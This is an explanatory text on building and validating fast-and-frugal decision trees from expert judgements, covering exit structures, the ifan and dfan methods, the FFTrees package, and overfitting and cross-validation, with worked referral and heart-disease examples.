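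Green and Mehr's coronary care tree has a positive exit followed by a negative one, which makes it fairly liberal. Luan and colleagues compared it with the other three exit structures on data from 89 patients, 15 of whom had infarctions, and judged it the best of the four. According to Woike and colleagues' counts, the tree sends 13 of the patients with infarctions to the coronary care unit at the ST-segment question and the other two at the last question. It also sends 35 of the 74 patients without infarctions there. The positive rake, which has a positive exit at the chest-pain question as well, would send about 64 of those 74 to the unit and could not find more infarctions, since the existing tree already finds all 15. So even someone most concerned about misses has no reason to choose the rake on these data.

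### What changes discrimination and what does not

A tree's exits mainly shift the balance between misses and false alarms. How well the tree separates positive from negative cases, which Luan and colleagues measure by d-prime, depends more on the cues. They calculated d-prime for all four exit structures in 6,006 artificial tasks with three cues. The cues were normally distributed within both the positive and the negative cases. The tasks differed in how well each cue separated the two groups, how strongly the cues correlated and where each cue's threshold lay.

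Cue quality mattered most. When the average d-prime of the three cues rose from 0.9 to 2.1, the trees' d-prime rose from 1.19 to 2.61. Raising the correlation between cues from 0 to 0.6 lowered the trees' d-prime from 2.17 to 1.76, because correlated cues partly repeat the same information. Cues of unequal quality worked slightly better than equally good cues with the same average quality, but only in the zig-zag trees, which benefit from checking one very good cue first. Making all the cue thresholds stricter or more lenient shifted the balance of errors but had practically no effect on d-prime, which stayed between 1.94 and 1.95.

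Adding cues improved discrimination only if the cues were good. Trees with five cues of declining quality discriminated about as well as trees with just the best three. However, the two extra cues increased the number of possible exit structures from four to 16, which allowed a finer choice of balance between misses and false alarms.

In the simulations, the four exit structures usually had similar d-primes within a task. In the heart-disease training set, six of the seven trees also have similar d-primes, between 1.65 and 1.79, while the positive rake has 1.40. But exits can affect discrimination considerably in a particular set of cases. In the coronary care data, changing the second exit from negative to positive lowers d-prime from 1.90 to 0.73, because it adds false alarms and no hits.

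Cue order matters less than one might expect. It makes no difference in a rake, which tests either whether any of its conditions holds or whether all of them do. In a three-cue zig-zag, only the choice of first cue matters, and discrimination was generally best when the best cue came first. More generally, if every exit from a given cue through the second-last is on the same side, that cue and all later ones can be reordered without changing any decision. In START, for example, the four questions after "can the person walk?" could come in any order.

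Three cues allow six orders and four exit structures, which gives 24 trees but only eight different sets of decisions. An analyst who fits a tree to an expert's decisions can't distinguish between trees that always agree. If a rake fits best, the decisions don't show which cue the expert considers first, and the order in the published diagram is the analyst's choice. Only other evidence, such as a record of the order in which the expert looked up the cues, could support that choice.

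### Trees and fuller models in small samples

Luan and colleagues also asked how much a tree loses by ignoring information. They compared the trees with two other models. The ideal observer of signal detection theory combines the exact values of all the cues in the best possible way. The majority model checks the cues one at a time and stops when two of the three agree, which is the rule that no tree can express. When all the properties of the cues were known, the averages over the 6,006 tasks were:

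| Model | d-prime | Cues used per case |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 2.37 | 3.00 |
| Fast-and-frugal trees | 1.94 | 1.75 |
| Majority model | 1.92 | 2.36 |

In practice, somebody has to learn those properties from cases. Luan and colleagues ran a second set of simulations in which each model started with ten known cases, then predicted each new case, received the right answer and revised its estimates. They used 18 of the artificial tasks and samples of 20, 40, 80, 200 and 2,000 cases. Sample size made no difference to the majority model or the rakes, and the zig-zags improved only a little between 20 and 2,000 cases. The ideal observer improved a great deal, but it did not overtake the simple models until the sample reached 200. Judgement analysts seldom have that many cases from one expert.

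The trees kept their advantage longer when points were deducted for looking up a cue. Luan and colleagues compared them with an optimal sequential model, which calculates after each cue whether another is worth the deduction. They estimated that this model needed about 800 cases to match the two best-suited trees under balanced payoffs, and about 1,500 when misses carried a heavy penalty. The majority model did about as well as the trees when payoffs were balanced and cues carried no deduction. It did worse when misses were heavily penalised or cues carried a deduction, because it looks up more cues and has no exits to rearrange. This comparison covered only one combination of cue properties, because the optimal model took ten computers more than three weeks to run.

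The comparison was somewhat uneven because the ideal observer had to estimate 18 quantities from the sample (three means, three variances and three correlations for positive cases, and the same for negative ones). The trees only had to learn the order of the cues, since Luan and colleagues had fixed the cues' thresholds and the exits beforehand, and a rake makes the same decisions whatever the order. The simulations therefore show, in part, that a model with less to estimate is less prone to estimation error. Luan and colleagues suggest that the ideal observer might do better in small samples if it ignored correlations and chose from a few rough thresholds.

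Woike and colleagues tested something close to this suggestion on their medical data. Naïve Bayes uses every cue but treats the cues as unrelated within each group of patients, so it has far fewer quantities to estimate than the ideal observer. They fitted it, nine kinds of tree and a method that memorises the share of sick patients for each cue profile on 2,500 random splits of each data set. With half the patients used for fitting, the trees beat memorising in 74 of 99 comparisons of sensitivity and false alarms, and lost in six. But they did not beat naïve Bayes. They roughly matched it in nine of the 11 data sets, and most of them did worse in the other two. This suggests that the trees owe much of their strength in small samples to ignoring the relations between cues, which a model that adds up all the evidence can also do.

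Naïve Bayes also had the highest percentage of correct answers, and no rake or zig-zag did better than memorising on that measure. Rakes and zig-zags have a set pattern of exits however rare the disease is, and a positive exit near the top produces many false alarms when few patients are ill. As the data became more one-sided, the most accurate trees began with more exits towards the more common answer. A tree that models an expert who says yes to only one case in ten should likewise start with negative exits.

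## Fitting a tree to recorded judgements

In the example with 40 referrals, the cues and their order were given. An analyst who starts from an expert's records has to work them out. According to Phillips and colleagues, every method for building a tree must determine which cues to use, what threshold separates yes from no on each cue, in what order to ask about the cues, and which exit to put at each one.

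To avoid searching every possible tree for the one that reproduces the most decisions, most methods score the cues separately and build only one tree or a handful. A full search is easy with three yes-or-no cues, but the heart-disease data have 13 cues, from which one can pick four in order in 17,160 ways. Each sequence has eight exit structures, which makes 137,280 trees even with one fixed threshold per cue. A search through so many trees is also likely to find some that match the records by chance.

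### Max and zig-zag

Martignon and colleagues proposed two methods, max and zig-zag, that an analyst can carry out with pencil and paper. Both split each numerical cue at its median. They then score each cue by its predictive values, as if that cue alone made the decision. Here these are the share of cases with the cue to which the expert said yes (positive) and the share of cases without it to which the expert said no (negative). For the 40 referrals, the values are as follows (the ifan method, described below, uses the last column):

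| Cue | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/14 = 0.86 | 18/26 = 0.69 | 0.75 |
| B | 18/27 = 0.67 | 11/13 = 0.85 | 0.725 |
| C | 14/20 = 0.70 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.70 |

Max ranks the cues by the larger of their two predictive values, which gives the order A, B, C. A cue gets a positive exit if its positive predictive value is larger, and a negative exit if its negative predictive value is larger. Cue A therefore has a positive exit and cue B a negative one. Cue C has both because it comes last. This is the positive-negative tree from the previous section, and it reproduces 32 of the doctor's 40 decisions.

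Zig-zag alternates positive and negative exits, and fixes this pattern before it orders the cues. It assigns each positive exit to the unused cue with the highest positive predictive value, and each negative exit to the unused cue with the highest negative predictive value. In the variant that Phillips and colleagues used, the predictive values of the top-ranked cue determine whether the first exit is positive or negative. In this example, the top-ranked cue is A, its exit is positive, and zig-zag produces the same tree as max.

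Starting with a negative exit gives a different tree, with the cues in the order B, A, C. A patient gets a yes only with B and at least one of the other two cues. This tree reproduces 15 referrals and 17 refusals, again 32 of the 40 decisions. The two trees give different answers for only two patients, the one with A and C and the one with A alone, and each tree matches the recorded decision for one of them. The records therefore give no reason to prefer the tree that begins with A over the one that begins with B.

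The median is a crude threshold. If a doctor refers everyone over 70 and the median age in the sample is 55, both methods put the threshold at 55 and misclassify the patients between 55 and 70. When a researcher has invented the cases, the median depends on the ages the researcher chose and is no evidence of the doctor's threshold.

Predictive values also don't reflect how many cases a cue can decide. Suppose two of the 40 patients have a further cue, D, and the doctor referred both. D has a positive predictive value of 1, so max ranks it first, and D must be checked in every case even though it decides only two. Ranking by balanced accuracy would put D last, at 0.55, because only two of the 20 referred patients have it.

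Max and zig-zag also put every available cue into the tree, and neither lets the analyst weight misses more heavily than false alarms. In tests on ten data sets, Phillips and colleagues found that max trees used 6.5 cues per case on average and zig-zag trees used 4.85. The trees from their own two methods, which limit the number of cues, used 1.85.

### Ifan and dfan

Those two methods are ifan and dfan. Each produces a "fan" of trees with different exit structures, from which the analyst picks one. With the settings that Phillips and colleagues published in 2017, ifan works like this:

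1. **Thresholds.** For a numerical cue, ifan tries 20 evenly spaced values between the lowest and the highest in the data. It tries each value in both directions (yes above it, or yes below it) and keeps the rule with the highest balanced accuracy. For a cue with named categories, such as type of chest pain, it starts from the category that works best alone and adds others for as long as balanced accuracy rises.
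2. **Cues and order.** It ranks the cues by balanced accuracy and keeps the best four.
3. **Exits.** It builds a tree for every exit structure.
4. **Pruning.** If fewer than 10% of the cases reach a question at the bottom of a tree, ifan removes that question and gives the one above it two exits.
5. **Choice.** It keeps the tree with the highest weighted accuracy, which by default means balanced accuracy.

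For the 40 referrals, ifan orders the cues A, B, C, as max does. It produces the same four trees as in the previous section, except that it prunes one of them. Only two of the 40 patients reach C in the negative-positive tree, so ifan drops that question, and the tree now gives a yes to patients who have both A and B. The shorter tree reproduces 11 referrals instead of 12, and its balanced accuracy falls from 0.775 to 0.75. The positive-negative tree still has the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.80, so ifan picks the same tree as max.

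Pruning also explains why the heart-disease data produced seven trees when four cues have eight exit structures. Two of the eight began with a negative exit followed by a positive one and differed only in their exit at the third question. Pruning made that question the last one in both, so the two trees became identical.

The 10% rule offers little protection in a small study. With 27 cases, a question that only three of them reach stays in the tree.

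ifan uses the weight w only in the last step, so w does not affect the thresholds or the order of the cues. An analyst can use w throughout, but in the experience of Phillips and colleagues this gave trees with lower weighted accuracy than building for balanced accuracy and applying w at the end.

Dfan starts with the same cue as ifan, but after each question it sets aside the cases the tree has already decided and recalculates every threshold and rank from the rest. Different exits leave different cases, so trees in the same fan can differ in their cues and cue order. In the referral example, if A has a positive exit, the 26 patients without A remain, and B is still the next best cue. If A has a negative exit, the 14 patients with A remain. Among these, C has a balanced accuracy of 0.875 and B only 0.71, so C becomes the second cue.

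### Interactions between cues

Max, zig-zag and ifan score each cue on all the cases, regardless of which cues are already in the tree, so they can choose redundant cues. If nearly all patients who take nitroglycerin have had a heart attack, and nearly all who have had a heart attack take nitroglycerin, ifan may include both cues among its four, although the second adds almost nothing. Dfan would score nitroglycerin only on the patients left after the question about heart attacks. Because nitroglycerin hardly separates those patients, dfan could choose a different cue.

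The meaning of a cue may also depend on another cue. Imagine a doctor who refers men over 50 and women over 65. A fast-and-frugal tree can express this policy if it asks about age twice:

1. Is the patient over 65? If yes, refer. If no, go on.
2. Is the patient a woman? If yes, do not refer. If no, go on.
3. Is the patient over 50? If yes, refer. If no, do not refer.

Ifan cannot build this tree because it uses each cue only once, with a single threshold. Dfan can build it by reusing a cue with a new threshold, but whether it does depends on which thresholds score best at each step.

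The drawback of this flexibility is that dfan bases its later choices on fewer and fewer cases. In the example, C overtook B because of two patients, the only ones of the 14 with A whom the doctor refused. Neither had C, and one had B. If that patient had also had C, C's balanced accuracy would have been 0.625 and B would have stayed in second place.

Phillips and colleagues adopt an argument by Martignon and her co-authors that the possibility of interactions between cues does not show how often they occur. If interactions are absent, or the training set is too small to estimate them, a method that looks for them will find accidental ones and predict new cases worse. On the ten data sets, ifan and dfan performed almost identically, but dfan took about six times as long to run. Those data sets contained between 68 and 17,895 cases, and studies of a single expert usually have fewer than 68.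 For a few dozen judgements, ifan is therefore safer unless the analyst already has a reason to expect a particular interaction.

### The matching heuristic

The methods so far work for any yes-or-no criterion, whether a diagnosis or a doctor's decision. Dhami fitted the matching heuristic specifically to the decisions of individual magistrates. The analyst first names one decision as focal, which for the magistrates was the punitive one, and treats the other as the default.

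Each cue then needs a critical value, the value that most often goes with the focal decision. The cue's utilisation validity is the share of cases with the critical value in which the expert made the focal decision. If "male" is the critical value of the defendant's gender, and a magistrate treated 14 of 18 men punitively, the cue's utilisation validity is 14/18, or 0.78. This is a positive predictive value with the magistrate's own decisions as the criterion.

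The model checks the cues in order of utilisation validity. As soon as one shows its critical value, the model gives the focal decision. If none of the first K cues does, it gives the default decision. To choose K, the analyst tries one cue, then two, and so on, and keeps the number that reproduces the most decisions in the training set. The analyst repeats the procedure for every expert, so two magistrates in the same study can have different critical values, cue orders and values of K. Other researchers have disputed how to choose both K and the critical values.

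If referral is the focal decision in the referral example, the critical value of all three cues is their presence, whether it is chosen by the number of referrals or by their share. The utilisation validities are the positive predictive values in the table above, so the order is A, C, B. B drops to last place because it is useful mainly when absent. The doctor refused 11 of the 13 patients without B, but a model that uses only signs in favour of referral does not take this into account.

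With K at 1, the model refers everyone with A and reproduces 30 of the 40 decisions. With K at 2, it also refers everyone with C and reproduces 29. With K at 3, it reproduces 26. The analyst therefore sets K to 1, which leaves only cue A in the model. This model matches two fewer decisions than the max tree. That difference is too small to support much of a conclusion about the doctor, especially as both models were tested on the cases used to fit them.

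The choice of focal decision can matter more. If the analyst makes refusal the focal decision, the critical values are the absence of each cue and the order becomes B, C, A. The best K is now 2, so the model refuses anyone who lacks B or C and refers everyone else. It again reproduces 30 of the 40 decisions. From the same records, and with equally good fit, one analyst would report that the doctor looks only at A and another that the doctor looks only at B and C. The punitive decision is a natural focal decision for magistrates, but neither referral nor refusal is an obvious choice for a doctor.

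### Fitting a tree under a limit on risk

All the methods above allow a tree to make many errors of one kind if it makes few of the other. Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, fit fast-and-frugal trees that decide which patients should receive a potentially harmful treatment. They set a fixed limit on the "treatment risk", the share of treated patients who do not benefit. Within that limit, they aim to minimise the number of patients, treated or not, who have a bad outcome.

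They illustrate the problem with patients evenly spread between the ages of 30 and 80. Without treatment, 80% have a bad outcome whatever their age. With treatment, the risk is zero at age 30 and rises steadily to 50% at age 80. Treating everyone leads to the fewest bad outcomes, but a quarter of the treated patients get no benefit. If the limit is 10%, the ideal tree treats patients up to age 50, because their risk with treatment averages 10%.

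To find such a tree from data, Ek and Zachariah divide the cases at random into two parts. They use the first part to grow trees one question at a time. At each step they choose the split that most reduces bad outcomes, and they let a tree grow only if it stays within a provisional limit. They repeat this for many different provisional limits. They use the second part to calculate a cautious upper estimate of each tree's treatment risk. A tree is eligible only if its upper estimate, and those of the trees grown under stricter limits, are below the limit they actually want. They choose the eligible tree with the fewest expected bad outcomes, aiming to respect that limit with a probability of at least 90%.

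Ek and Zachariah tried this on data from 4,218 pupils in a Tennessee experiment on class size. The treatment was a small class in first grade, and the bad outcome was a test score at or below the median. The method assigned nobody to a small class when the limit was low and everybody when it was high. At limits of 35% and 40%, it produced two-question trees that assigned some of the pupils to small classes.

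The guarantee depends on assumptions about how people came to be treated. In a simulation where a hidden factor influenced both treatment and outcome, the trees broke the limit too often when the method ignored this factor. They stayed within the limit when the method allowed for the estimated odds of treatment being wrong by a factor of two.

The trees in this work predict what happened to patients and pupils, so they do not model any expert. One could adapt the idea to expert judgements by limiting the share of the tree's yes cases in which the expert said no. In the referral example, this share is 41% for the positive-positive tree, 20% for the positive-negative tree, 8% for the negative-positive tree and zero for the negative-negative tree. A limit of 10% would rule out the first two, including the tree with the best balanced accuracy.

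A guarantee would be hard to obtain with so few cases, though. If a tree gave 13 yes answers on fresh cases and one was wrong, a standard 90% upper limit on the true share of wrong yes answers would be about 27%.

### Trees from interviews and task knowledge

An analyst can also draw a tree without fitting it to recorded judgements, by interviewing the expert or by using knowledge of the task, for example from a hospital's written guideline. In an interview, the analyst might ask the expert which one finding would settle a case, and in which direction. The answer gives a cue, a threshold and an exit. The analyst then asks what the expert would look at if that finding were absent, and continues until both answers to a question lead to a decision. The analyst uses the recorded judgements only afterwards, to check how many the tree reproduces.

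*Manually specifying FFTs* (Neth and Phillips, 2025) points out that a tree specified by hand has not been adjusted to the training set, so there is no reason to expect it to do better there than on other cases. This makes checking the tree against recorded judgements more informative, because every judgement can count as a test, as long as whoever drew the tree had not studied the judgements first.

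A hand-made tree can do no better than guessing. Neth and Phillips's first example predicts heart disease from sex, age and the thallium scan, in that order. It correctly identifies 91% of patients with the disease but only 10% of those without it, so its balanced accuracy is about 0.5.

Their second example performs much better. It uses the same cues, order and exits as the heart-disease tree that the software had fitted to some of the same patients, differing only in the threshold for the coloured vessels. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how well people can draw trees from knowledge alone.

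In interviews, experts may recite the textbook procedure or be unable to describe what they do. A poor match with the records would show that something is wrong, but not whether the expert gave a false account or decided inconsistently. But an interview can provide evidence that the records lack. The two zig-zag trees, one starting with A and the other with B, fit the 40 referrals equally well. If the doctor says "I never refer anyone without B", that favours the tree that starts with B. The records are mostly consistent with this claim, since the doctor referred only two of the 13 patients without B.

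The analyst can also combine the two approaches, for example by taking the cues and thresholds from the interview and fitting the order and exits to the data. This rules out cues that the expert never looked at, and it reduces the number of choices that chance patterns in a small training set can influence.

### The FFTrees package

FFTrees, which Phillips and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a package for the free statistics language R. Their latest release is version 2.1.0, from September 2025. They also have a development version, 2.1.0.9003, and updated several of its guides in November 2026.

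The package has changed since the 2017 article. The manual by Phillips and colleagues offers only ifan and dfan, with ifan as the default. The developers began phasing out max and zig-zag in version 1.5.7, according to the list of changes on R-universe (2025). For a numerical cue, the software now tries 10 thresholds by default, half as many as in 2017, and it can use the median instead. The same data may therefore give a different tree, so researchers repeating an older analysis need to check the version and settings.

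Users can also choose what the software maximises. The options include overall, balanced and weighted accuracy, d-prime, and any formula the user writes in terms of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The software can instead minimise cost, including the price of looking up each cue. In 2017 the package could calculate what a tree cost to use but ignored cost when building one. It therefore put the expensive thallium scan ahead of the $1 question about chest pain, although the two cues were about equally accurate.

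An analyst who has built a tree from interviews can describe it to the package in words, such as "If age > 20, predict TRUE", and the package applies it to the data. Other functions reorder the questions of an existing tree, flip its exits, or add and remove questions. An analyst can use them to check whether a fitted tree is clearly better than similar trees or only one of several that do equally well.

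That check is worth making because when two cues have the same score, the function *fftrees_grow_fan* arbitrarily picks whichever comes first in its list. Ties are common with yes-or-no cues and a few dozen cases, so a published cue order may depend partly on how the data file was laid out. The 2017 version of the software included a function that fitted trees to random halves of the data and counted how often each cue appeared. The development version's list of functions no longer includes it, but a few lines of code can do the same job.

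Version 2.1.0 also dropped the built-in comparisons with logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and support vector machines (another standard classification method). To test whether a tree reproduces an expert's decisions better than a regression does, researchers now have to fit the regression in another package, using the same training and testing cases for both models.

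Unless the user supplies a testing set or asks the software to split the data, it fits the tree to every case and leaves none for testing. Phillips and Neth explain that when the user prints the result, the figures shown are for the training set. A researcher who enters an expert's 40 judgements and copies down the first accuracy figure is therefore reporting how well the tree matches the same judgements that determined its cues, thresholds, order and exits.

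## Why accuracy on unseen cases is the preferred evidence

That figure usually overstates how well the tree would match the expert's next 40 judgements. An analyst who picks the cues, thresholds, order and exits that best fit a training set also fits chance patterns in that set that will not recur in new cases, a problem called overfitting. To measure how well the tree predicts new cases, researchers leave some cases out of the fitting and test the tree on those.

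### Signal and noise

Phillips and colleagues describe data as a mixture of signal and noise. The signal is the stable pattern, such as a doctor's habit of referring patients with a certain symptom. The noise is the unpredictable part, such as a referral the doctor made at the end of a long day and would not make again. A fitting method cannot fully separate the two, so it adjusts the model partly to noise.

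For example, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, fitted polynomial curves to New York's average temperature on each day of 2004. A polynomial of higher degree can have more bends. The 25th-degree curve missed the 2004 temperatures by 4.3 °F on average and the 4th-degree curve by 5.1 °F. But when they used the same curves to predict 2005, the 4th-degree curve did best, and the error gradually grew as the degree rose further. Curves of the second and third degree did worse than the 4th-degree curve in both years because they were too simple to follow the seasons, a fault known as underfitting.

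Training accuracy cannot reveal overfitting, because a flexible model that includes a simpler one as a special case always fits the training set at least as well. The 25th-degree curve becomes a 4th-degree curve if 21 of its coefficients are zero, so the fitting method gives them other values only if doing so improves the fit.

For linear regression, one can calculate the size of the effect. Suppose an expert's ratings are a weighted sum of the cues plus noise with variance σ², and an analyst estimates p coefficients from n ratings. The expected mean squared error is then:

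on the training set: σ² × (1 − p/n)

on new ratings of the same cases: σ² × (1 + p/n)

With 40 ratings, a regression on nine cues and a constant has p = 10, and its expected error is 0.75σ² on the training set and 1.25σ² on new ratings. If the expert uses only three of the nine cues, a regression on those three has expected errors of 0.9σ² and 1.1σ². The larger regression therefore fits the training set better but predicts new ratings less accurately. With 400 ratings, its expected errors would be 0.975σ² and 1.025σ², and the problem would almost disappear.

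The most flexible model of yes-or-no decisions memorises the more common answer for each combination of cues. In the example with 40 referrals, the three cues give eight combinations, and memorising the answers reproduces 33 decisions, the most that any rule using only these cues can reproduce. The best tree reproduces 32. With ten unrelated cues, each present in half the patients, there would be 1,024 combinations, and nearly every one of the 40 patients would have a unique combination. Memorising would then reproduce almost all 40 decisions but give no answer for most new patients.

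### Why judgement analysis is prone to overfitting

Few experts have time to judge more than several dozen cases, and the analyst often has many cues to try. Suppose a doctor decides 40 cases by tossing a coin, and the analyst records 20 yes-or-no cues that are unrelated to the decisions or to each other. If each cue can count either for or against referral, there is an 81% chance that at least one will match 26 or more of the decisions. The analyst could then report a one-cue model that is right 65% of the time, although it would match only about half of the doctor's next decisions. A tree with several cues, adjustable thresholds and a choice of exits has many more ways to match the decisions by chance.

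Real cues also tend to be correlated, and when two cues carry nearly the same information, which of them fits a particular sample better is a matter of chance. Regression has a related problem, since its weights for the two cues can differ greatly between samples. Predictions may hardly suffer as long as the cues stay correlated, so accuracy on new cases can be more stable than the list of cues in the model. Phillips and colleagues checked the list for the heart-disease data by fitting 100 trees to random halves of the patients. The three cues in their main tree were also the ones that appeared most often in the 100 trees. This supports the choice of cues, though any two halves shared about half their patients.

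Another difficulty is that the models being compared are rarely equally flexible. Statisticians have formulas that penalise a regression for its number of coefficients, but it isn't clear what to count in a tree. A finished tree may have only three questions, but to build it ifan may have tried 40 rules for each numerical cue (20 thresholds in two directions), dropped all but four cues and compared eight exit structures. A testing set makes the count unnecessary because both models predict the same new cases.

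The most basic reason for testing on new cases is that analysts make claims that extend beyond the cases they have seen. An analyst who reports that a doctor refers patients with cue A is describing a policy, which applies to the 41st patient as well as the first 40. Training accuracy would be the right measure if the analyst only wanted a short summary of 40 past decisions, perhaps for an audit.

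Researchers do not always test their models on unseen cases. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* (2026) found published models with no description of a separate set of test cases. Without such a set, according to the guidance, nobody can tell whether a model overfits.

### Ways of keeping cases out of the fitting

The simplest procedure is to split the data once into a training set and a testing set. Phillips and colleagues fitted the heart-disease tree to 150 patients and tested it on 153 others. Its accuracy was 80% on the training set and 82% on the testing set. Sensitivity rose from 0.82 to 0.88, while specificity fell from 0.79 to 0.76. The tree was the same in both sets, so the small rise in accuracy means only that the testing patients happened to be slightly easier for it to classify.

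A single split is wasteful when cases are scarce. If an expert has judged 40 cases, splitting them in half leaves 20 for choosing the tree and 20 for checking it, which is too few for either. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of published advice, discourages the practice, but it is common. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* found that 25 of 62 cancer models relied on it.

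With repeated random splits, the analyst divides the cases many times, fits a new tree each time and averages the testing scores. This keeps the result from depending on one lucky or unlucky split. But even 2,500 splits of 62 patients use data from only those 62 patients, so the average can be very stable and still be wrong for patients in general.

In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the cases into k equal groups, leaves each group out in turn, fits a tree to the rest and uses it to predict the judgements in the group left out. With 40 judgements and k set to 10, each tree is fitted to 36 judgements and predicts the other four. After ten rounds, every judgement has one prediction, from a tree fitted without it.

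The analyst must repeat the whole fitting, including the choice of cues and thresholds, in every round of cross-validation. Suppose the analyst of the coin-tossing doctor first used all 40 cases to find the cue that matched 26 decisions, then cross-validated with that cue fixed. The cue would still match 26 of the 40 decisions, and the meaningless 65% would look like successful prediction.

Ten rounds can also produce ten different trees, and the published tree, fitted to all 40 judgements, may differ from all of them. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression the procedure estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the model at hand. They show that the same applies to most popular estimates of prediction error. A cross-validation score of 75% is therefore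 an estimate of how well trees fitted in this way to about 36 of the doctor's judgements tend to predict. To score a particular tree, an analyst can fit it to a training set, leave it unchanged and test it on separate cases, as Phillips and colleagues did with the heart-disease tree.

Cross-validation also makes it harder to calculate a margin of error, because the training sets overlap and every case is used for both fitting and testing. Bates and colleagues found that the usual intervals can be much too narrow, and they propose a nested form of cross-validation that often corrects this. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) offers another solution, but its guarantee holds for large samples, not for a few dozen judgements.

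### How much one test can show

For a fixed tree and a separate testing set, a standard 95% interval for accuracy is

accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of testing cases)

The heart-disease tree classified 125 of 153 patients correctly, or 82%, which gives an interval of roughly 76% to 88%. Its sensitivity is less certain because only 73 of the patients had the disease. It detected 64 of them, which gives an interval for sensitivity of about 80% to 95%.

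Tests on a single expert are much less precise. If a tree matches 16 of 20 decisions, a confidence interval suited to small samples runs from about 58% to 92%. The tree might be excellent or hardly better than always giving the expert's more common answer.

Averaging over 50 experts with 20 testing cases each gives 1,000 predictions, which shrinks the margin of error around an average accuracy of 80% to about 2.5 percentage points if the predictions are independent. They are not independent if all 50 experts judged the same 20 cases, because one odd case can then produce 50 errors. Such a study may still show convincingly which model predicts better on average, but not which model suits a particular expert.

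When two models predict the same cases, any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases on which they disagree. Suppose a tree and a regression disagree on four of 20 decisions, and the tree is right about three of those. The tree's accuracy is ten percentage points higher, but if both models were equally likely to be right about each disagreement, a split of three to one or more, in either direction, would occur 62.5% of the time.

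A test can also overstate a tree's accuracy if the analyst uses it to choose the tree. Suppose seven unrelated rules would each be right 80% of the time in the long run. The best of the seven will score about 84% on average on 153 testing cases, and about 91% on 20 cases. The excess over 80% is overfitting to the testing set. Trees from the same fan share cues and make many of the same errors, so the excess would be smaller for them but would not disappear.

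The FFTrees software chooses a tree from the fan by its training score, so the choice does not inflate the test score. An analyst who wants to compare trees on fresh cases before choosing needs three sets, one for fitting, one for choosing and one for the final test. The same applies to any other choice made after seeing test results, such as a new value of w, a different focal decision for the matching heuristic or the removal of an awkward cue. *Translating predictive models into clinical practice* (2026) presents trees for predicting delirium after surgery and favours those with fewer cues when several predict about equally well. Preferring short trees inflates the score less than picking the highest scorer, but an analyst who uses the test cases to decide which trees predict equally well has still used them for choosing.

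### Other experts, later cases and other places

The two halves of a random split differ only by chance (passage quoted in the review *Artificial Intelligence and Child Abuse and Neglect*). They come from the same experts, hospital and months. A good testing score is therefore evidence that the tree will predict further cases from the same source, but not that it would stay accurate for other experts, times or places.

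To test whether one tree describes doctors in general, a researcher can leave out all of one doctor's judgements at a time. With 20 doctors, the researcher fits a tree to the judgements of 19, predicts those of the twentieth and repeats this for each doctor. A random split of the pooled judgements would put decisions by every doctor into both halves, so habits peculiar to those 20 could raise the measured accuracy. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* used the same design with regions in place of doctors, refitting 16 models without one region, predicting deaths in that region and repeating this for each of seven regions.

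Holding out experts does not test a tree on new cases if all the experts judged the same ones, as they often do in judgement analysis. If 20 doctors judge the same 40 patients, a model could predict the twentieth doctor quite well by storing the majority decision of the other 19 for each patient. To test a tree on both new doctors and new patients, the researcher has to keep some patients out of the fitting as well. A low score may mean that the doctors have stable policies that differ from one another, in which case a separate tree for each doctor would do better than a common one.

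Testing on later cases can reveal that a policy has changed. Green and Mehr's residents sent 90% of patients to the coronary care unit in 1984–85 and about 55% in the later trial. A tree that reproduced the early decisions perfectly and still sent 90% of patients to the unit could match at most 65% of the later decisions. A random split of the 1984–85 records would not have revealed this change.

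Sources on medical prediction differ on how strong a test on later cases is. *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* (2025) prefers testing on later cases to k-fold cross-validation because a model in use always has to predict the future. The review of published advice calls this a weak form of validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) advises against splitting by time when building a model. A model fitted to the older cases may be out of date, while one fitted to the newer cases can only be tested on the past. An analyst of expert judgement faces the same choice, since a tree fitted to old records may describe a policy the expert has given up.

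Another hospital or court usually provides a harder test, because its cases differ and its staff may define or measure the cues differently. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* adds the further step of trying a rule on a different kind of patient, such as children instead of adults. The more the new cases differ from the old ones, the stronger the test. If a tree for one hospital's doctors also predicts decisions at another, it probably reflects something the two groups share, such as their training. If it fails there, the reason may be a different policy, different patients, or a cue that has the same name but another meaning.

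### Trees against other methods on ten data sets

Phillips and colleagues compared trees with more complex methods on ten public data sets, which covered subjects such as heart disease, credit and yeast and had between six and 280 cues. They split each data set randomly in half 100 times, each time fitting every method to one half and measuring its balanced accuracy on the other. They wanted to find out how well trees predict in general, and did not claim that trees describe how anyone thinks.

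Of the four ways of fitting a tree, ifan and dfan had the highest mean balanced accuracy (0.81), followed by zig-zag (0.75) and max (0.64). Max did no better than guessing in a quarter of its runs.

This poor result has much to do with the measure, balanced accuracy. Woike and colleagues explain that when fewer than half the cases are positive and the analyst splits cues at the median, most cues have a higher negative than positive predictive value. Max then gives them negative exits, and the tree rarely classifies a case as positive. When positive cases are common, the reverse happens. Such a tree gets many cases right by favouring the more common answer, but this does not raise its balanced accuracy. Woike and colleagues also measured the percentage of correct answers on their own 11 medical data sets, and on that measure max beat zig-zag.

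Phillips and colleagues then compared the ifan trees with six other methods. Ordinary decision trees can branch at every answer. Regularised regression is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which makes it less prone to overfitting. Support vector machines look for the boundary that best separates the two groups. They repeatedly crashed on two data sets, so their published average of 0.86 covers only eight. The right-hand column below gives every method's average for those eight:

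| Method | Ten data sets | Eight data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-and-frugal trees (ifan) | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary decision trees | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Naïve Bayes | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Random forests | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Support vector machines | – | 0.86 |

(The article gives the trees' average as 0.83 here but as 0.81 in the comparison of fitting methods.)

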